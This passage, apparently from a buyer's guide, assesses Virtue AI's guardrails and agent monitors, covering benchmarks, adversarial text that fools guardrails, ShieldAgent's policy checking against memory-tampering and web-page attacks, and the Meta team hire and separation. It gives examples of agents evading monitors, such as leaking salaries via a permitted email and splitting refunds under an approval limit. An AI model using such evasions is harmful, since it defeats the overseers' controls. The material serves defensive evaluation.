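| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

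Llama Guard 4 is nearly as good as any on cybersecurity but almost useless on the EU's AI Act. Microsoft's guardrail caught almost nothing, presumably because it looks for other kinds of harm. Amazon's guardrail beat Microsoft's in every field in this test but lost to it in the figures that Together AI published for VirtueGuard. A change of test data was enough to reverse the order, which is a strong reason to ask Virtue AI what data it used.

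Kang and colleagues then took examples that five of the best guardrails had all caught and added text designed to fool the guardrails. In finance, the 5-billion-parameter version of IBM's guardrail now missed 84% of them, while WildGuard missed 4%. The two had almost the same F1 scores on ordinary finance examples, 0.85 and 0.87, so a bank that compared only those scores would not have seen this difference.

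Kang and colleagues did not include VirtueGuard among the 19, although Li is an author with a Virtue AI affiliation and the company helped to fund the work. Harsh and colleagues and Artificial Analysis did not test it either. Harsh and colleagues covered only open models, which may explain why they left it out, but Kang and colleagues included commercial products from Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. The company's researchers therefore had a suitable test available, and a VirtueGuard score on it would be more useful to a bank than the 0.89.

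### Rules that the customer writes

PolicyGuard, which Virtue AI (2026) announced on April 28, is meant for companies whose rules are not on any standard list. An employee can describe a forbidden behaviour in ordinary language or upload an existing policy as a PDF, and PolicyGuard turns either into a rule it can enforce. Customers can also add more than 30 ready-made sets of rules, including the EU's AI Act and the rules of FINRA, which oversees American brokers. A tool called Policy Lab refines the rules over time without retraining the model. PolicyGuard explains each decision to allow or block something, which should help auditors.

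Neither the announcement nor Help Net Security's report, *Virtue AI PolicyGuard turns AI policies into enforceable runtime guardrails* (2026), gives accuracy figures. Research elsewhere suggests the approach can work. Hoover and colleagues (2026), in *DynaGuard*, trained a guardrail to follow rules written by its users and found that it was competitive with leading reasoning models and took a fraction of the time. But the task is hard. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes models built for the same purpose. The larger one was 46.3% accurate when applying several policies at once, compared with 43.2% for OpenAI's more general GPT-5 reasoning model.

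Adding sets of rules also adds false alarms. If each of 30 sets wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, and their mistakes were independent, together they would flag 26%. Real mistakes overlap, so the total would be lower, but a customer would still benefit from adding one set at a time and checking how many more requests PolicyGuard blocks.

### Checking a sequence of actions

The DecodingTrust-Agent Platform tests showed that a guardrail for agents has to check what they do as well as what they write. It also has to track their earlier actions. Suppose an agent in a personnel department opens the salary file and later emails an outside accountant, both of which are part of its job. If the email contains the salaries, the agent has leaked them. A guardrail that receives only "send the attached file to this address" can't distinguish this email from a legitimate one, so any threshold would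 block both or allow both.

Totals cause the same problem. If refunds above $100 need a manager's approval, an agent can pay out $900 without approval by making ten refunds of $90, because each one is under the limit.

ActionGuard, part of the AgentSuite package, checks such sequences. According to the company's announcement, *Virtue AI introduces first end-to-end security platform for enterprise AI agents*, it follows an agent's actions in real time, alerts users to insecure ones and accepts a customer's own policies. An alert may come too late if the agent has already sent the money. The company also promises to prevent insecure actions, which is probably the job of another component, the Unified Agent Gateway. SiliconANGLE describes the gateway as an intermediary between agents and the servers that connect them to their tools, so it could stop a call before it happens. Customers may want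 to ask which violations AgentSuite stops and which only produce an alert.

Virtue AI has published no test results for ActionGuard, but it helped fund research on the same problem. In *ShieldAgent*, Chen, Kang and Li (2025) built an agent that supervises other agents. It uses a language model to extract rules from policy documents and translate them into temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, such as "the user must confirm before the agent deletes anything". It then groups the rules by the action they govern.

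When the supervised agent is about to act, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules for that action. It searches the earlier steps for the facts it needs, such as whether the user confirmed, and runs a program to check each rule. Some extracted rules will be wrong or unimportant, so each has a weight learned from examples. ShieldAgent combines the weighted rules into one probability for taking the action and another for not taking it. It allows the action only if the first probability exceeds the second by at least a set threshold, which the customer can raise where mistakes would do serious harm.

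Chen, Kang and Li tested ShieldAgent on six simulated websites, using attacks that tampered with the agent's memory or altered the web pages it visited. ShieldAgent judged about 91% of the action sequences correctly, with a false positive rate of 4.8%, and identified 90% of the broken rules. GPT-4o, given the same policies and asked for a verdict, was right about 75% of the time and identified only 32% of the broken rules. The gap in identifying rules matters to a compliance officer, who has to know which one an agent broke.

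ShieldAgent was slow, taking about 32 seconds per sequence. This was 58% less than having GPT-4o check every rule in turn, but about 4,000 times the 8 milliseconds advertised for VirtueGuard. Such a delay might be acceptable before a large payment, but hardly in a customer chat. The AgentSuite announcement does not mention ShieldAgent or give a speed for ActionGuard, so it is unclear whether the product checks rules this thoroughly.

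ShieldAgent also failed to prevent many violations. When it gave an agent feedback at each step, the share of successful tasks that complied with policy rose from 47% to 65% on a shopping site and from 23% to 51% on GitLab, a service for storing and managing code.

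## Customers, the hiring by Meta and the October 2026 separation

Virtue AI has published few test results for its products, so a buyer may look to its list of customers for reassurance. The strongest evidence for that list is a model card that ServiceNow, a customer, wrote for its own users. Most of the rest comes from news reports or from the company's homepage, *One Security Solution for Your Entire AI Stack*, which an unofficial site copied in April 2026.

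| Organisation | Evidence | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | Its own model card | It uses VirtueGuard-Text-Lite to detect offensive content and prompt injection |
| Uber | A product manager's statement on Virtue AI's homepage | Joint work on content guardrails |
| Glean | Its chief executive's statement on the same page | A collaboration on security, with no product named |
| AllianceBernstein (asset manager) | The title and authors of a case study | Joint work on AI in finance |
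| Meta | One news article | It was a customer before June 2026 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and NIST (the US standards institute) | News reports | Earlier work, with few details |

ServiceNow builds VirtueGuard into software it sells to other businesses, so some companies may rely on the model without having signed a contract with Virtue AI.

Kai Wang, who manages Uber's AI platform products, said Uber was working closely with Virtue AI to put guardrails into its generative AI applications. He did not make clear whether the guardrails were already checking live traffic. Arvind Jain of Glean said the collaboration helped his company stay ahead of new threats. Glean also appears as a customer of a rival product from Palo Alto Networks, a much larger security company, so it may not rely on Virtue AI alone.

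The homepage's other endorsements are weaker than they look because some endorsers have ties to Virtue AI and others give few details. Lip-Bu Tan is an investor, and Together AI, whose chief executive also gave an endorsement, has sold access to VirtueGuard. Zinan Lin of Microsoft Research, who praised the red teaming platform, is a co-author of DecodingTrust. Venu Vasudevan of Procter & Gamble recommended "platforms like Virtue AI" without saying that Procter & Gamble uses one. The most specific endorsement comes from Sharad Sundararajan of Emergence AI, a company that builds agents. Sundararajan said that Virtue AI's guardrails ran 30 times faster than comparable ones Emergence had tested, but did not name the others or describe the test.

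### The AllianceBernstein study and the work for AI laboratories

*Building Trustworthy AI in Finance*, the AllianceBernstein case study, could be the most useful item on the list for a bank. It is dated September 10, 2025, and was written by Andrew Chin, Vinayaka Holla, and two of Virtue AI's founders, Li and Koyejo. The homepage gives no findings and the study is hard to find, so it is unclear what the authors measured.

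A buyer can ask Virtue AI for a copy of the study and check it against the company's own standards. According to Leiphone, these include the number of vulnerabilities found, the share of attacks blocked, the false positive rate, the delay and the time saved before launch. Unless the study includes figures from before and after AllianceBernstein started using the product, it is an endorsement rather than evidence.

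Gold reported that Virtue AI had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and NIST but did not say what it did for them. Leiphone describes safety evaluations of models and agents for leading AI laboratories, which it does not name. This may be the same work. A Korean news report, *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속* (전, 2026), describes the NIST work only as projects on AI security.

None of this shows how large the jobs were or whether a laboratory changed a model because of Virtue AI's findings. Laboratories often publish a document on safety testing, called a system card, with a new model, and they sometimes credit outside testers in it. A buyer can ask Virtue AI which system cards mention its work.

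### From customer to employer

Leiphone reported on July 14, 2026 that Meta's relationship with Virtue AI began as a strategic partnership. Meta had its own safety teams and was hard to convince, but after using Virtue AI's products for some time, it became interested in the team that built them. Leiphone does not say which products Meta used. Its account appears to come from Virtue AI's side, since it describes the team's private deliberations at length.

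According to Leiphone, Meta's plans for personal agents attracted the team to the company. These agents would learn a user's preferences and carry out tasks, perhaps with access to the user's email and calendar. Meta could offer them to billions of people. The team had spent two years working on the dangers of such agents.

Li and the others also had doubts. They considered their freedom to do research, whether the team would stay together, what would happen to the products, their duties to existing customers, and whether they would influence Meta's core systems or have only a marginal role. Other companies had shown interest in buying Virtue AI, though Leiphone does not name them. The team chose Meta because its product plans and security needs best matched their experience.

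On June 25, 2026, Axios reported that Li, Song, Koyejo and other staff were joining Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI division. It had seen an internal Meta post announcing the hires. The founders had worried about keeping the team together, but Li and Song would report to Nat Friedman, an executive in the division, while Koyejo would report to Rob Fergus, who runs FAIR, Meta's fundamental research laboratory.

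Song became vice-president of AI research, according to *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta* by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Chow (2026) gave Song the same job title on June 29 in *Meta’s new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*. It is unclear what Guestrin, the fourth founder, did next.

Leiphone called the deal an acquisition in its headline, but its article described something closer to the team hires common in Silicon Valley. Axios described it as a team hire and compared it with Meta's March hiring of the people behind Dreamer, a startup that helped users build agents.

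The difference matters to Virtue AI's customers because a company that buys a supplier usually takes on its contracts, whereas one that hires the supplier's staff leaves the supplier to fulfil them with fewer people. The parties did not disclose the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta also paid for a licence to the software or took a stake in the company.

### The separation

On October 2, 2026, Gold reported that Meta was letting go of the employees it had hired from Virtue AI. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, blamed clashing work styles and said "the arrangement didn't work out as planned". Stone added that Meta Superintelligence Labs was still focused on AI safety, alignment and the risks of the most advanced models.

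Gold wrote that the staff left four months after joining, while 전 wrote that they left after a little over three. Gold's report came 99 days after Axios reported the hires, which fits the shorter figure better, but the staff may have started before Axios' report.

"Work styles" could mean many things, from how fast a team releases products to whether its researchers may publish their results. Stone did not criticise the team's technical work or Virtue AI's products, so the statement gives buyers no reason to assume a fault in either. Stone gave only Meta's account. Li, Song and Koyejo do not appear to have published their own, so their reasons and any complaints about Meta remain unknown.

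Gold and 전 connect the departures with the wider argument over AI regulation. 전 notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks developers should decide for themselves how fast to move. But Stone does not mention regulation when explaining the split, and saying that this argument caused it would be a guess.

### The company without its founders

Virtue AI carried on under Shaikh and Le, whose experience is in sales and finance. They may be well suited to keeping customers, but the company needed researchers to deliver what it had promised. In early June, according to an unofficial copy of its homepage, it claimed to turn academic breakthroughs into defences for businesses "in days, not months". Three of the academics behind that claim left within weeks.

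They had also done much of the work of explaining the products. Li presented the recorded demonstration of AgentSuite with a colleague, Wenbo Guo. How many other staff went to Meta is not public, but losing three founders and several colleagues would have been serious even if Virtue AI had grown to the 50 people Li planned.

It is unclear whether any of them has gone back. In October, Song was still described as a professor at Berkeley and co-director of a research centre there, so Song at least seems to have kept a university post. A buyer should ask Virtue AI who now leads its research, how many of the people who built VirtueRed and VirtueGuard still work there, and which of the customers on its homepage have renewed their contracts since June. The customers can confirm whether they have renewed.

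### What to settle before signing

Many software contracts let a customer end the contract if another company buys the supplier. If Meta only hired Virtue AI's staff, as Axios described, such a clause might not have applied. A customer can ask for a clause that also applies when named technical staff leave, and for a minimum notice period before Virtue AI closes a service.

The buyer's engineers have to decide whether the application should let every message through unchecked or refuse them all when the guardrail stops responding. A bank might accept unchecked messages in a tool that searches its staff handbook, but it would need an agent that makes payments to refuse all messages.

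A guardrail hosted on the supplier's servers stops working if those servers shut down. Virtue AI's June homepage offered a choice between a hosted service and installation entirely on the customer's own machines. An installed copy should keep working without the supplier if the licence allows it and the software doesn't need to contact Virtue AI to run. Customers can test whether the software needs that connection by disconnecting the machine from the internet during a trial.

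Customers who cannot run the model themselves could ask for escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the model and its code and releases them if the supplier fails. They may not be able to rely on another host, since Together AI already lists VirtueGuard as unavailable on its pay-as-you-go service. Customers should also be able to export their own policies and test results in a format that another supplier's product can read.

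An installed copy will become less useful as attackers find new methods. Virtue AI should be able to list every update it has released since June 2026, with the date, what it changed and how quickly it followed the attack it was meant to stop. The buyer can also test VirtueGuard and a rival product on a hundred attacks that researchers published before June and a hundred published afterwards. Both products should do worse on the newer attacks if those are simply harder, but if only VirtueGuard's recall falls, its updates have probably slowed.

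Independence is harder to guarantee by contract. A testing company that hopes a customer will hire its staff or buy it has a reason to test that customer's products less strictly. There is no sign that Virtue AI did this for Meta, but a buyer comparing Meta's models with others would want to know about the relationship.

Confidentiality is a more immediate concern, because a red teaming report describes how to break the customer's system. Anthropic and OpenAI had both been clients of Virtue AI, and people who may have studied their models' weaknesses were now working for Meta, a competitor. Confidentiality agreements normally forbid staff from sharing what they learned, but a former client would find it hard to prove a breach.

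Some customers will not accept that risk. According to Villpress' *Cracks are forming in Meta’s partnership with Scale AI*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, Meta invested billions of dollars in Scale AI, which prepares data for training models. Soon afterwards, OpenAI and Google said they would stop working with it. Scale AI then laid off 200 people in its data-labelling business, which its chief executive blamed partly on changes in demand. Customers who don't mind the conflict of interest can still suffer when others leave, because the supplier has less money to serve them. It is unclear whether any of Virtue AI's customers left after the Meta deal. The cases also differ because Meta invested publicly in Scale AI, while there is no report that it took a stake in Virtue AI.

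The separation removed part of the conflict, but Meta could still be a customer or hold a licence. A buyer can ask about both, and can require Virtue AI to disclose any future deal in which a customer invests in the company or hires its staff. The contract can also limit who may read the buyer's test results and set a date for deleting them. If a regulator or board will rely on the results, a second tester that doesn't sell guardrails is worth paying for.
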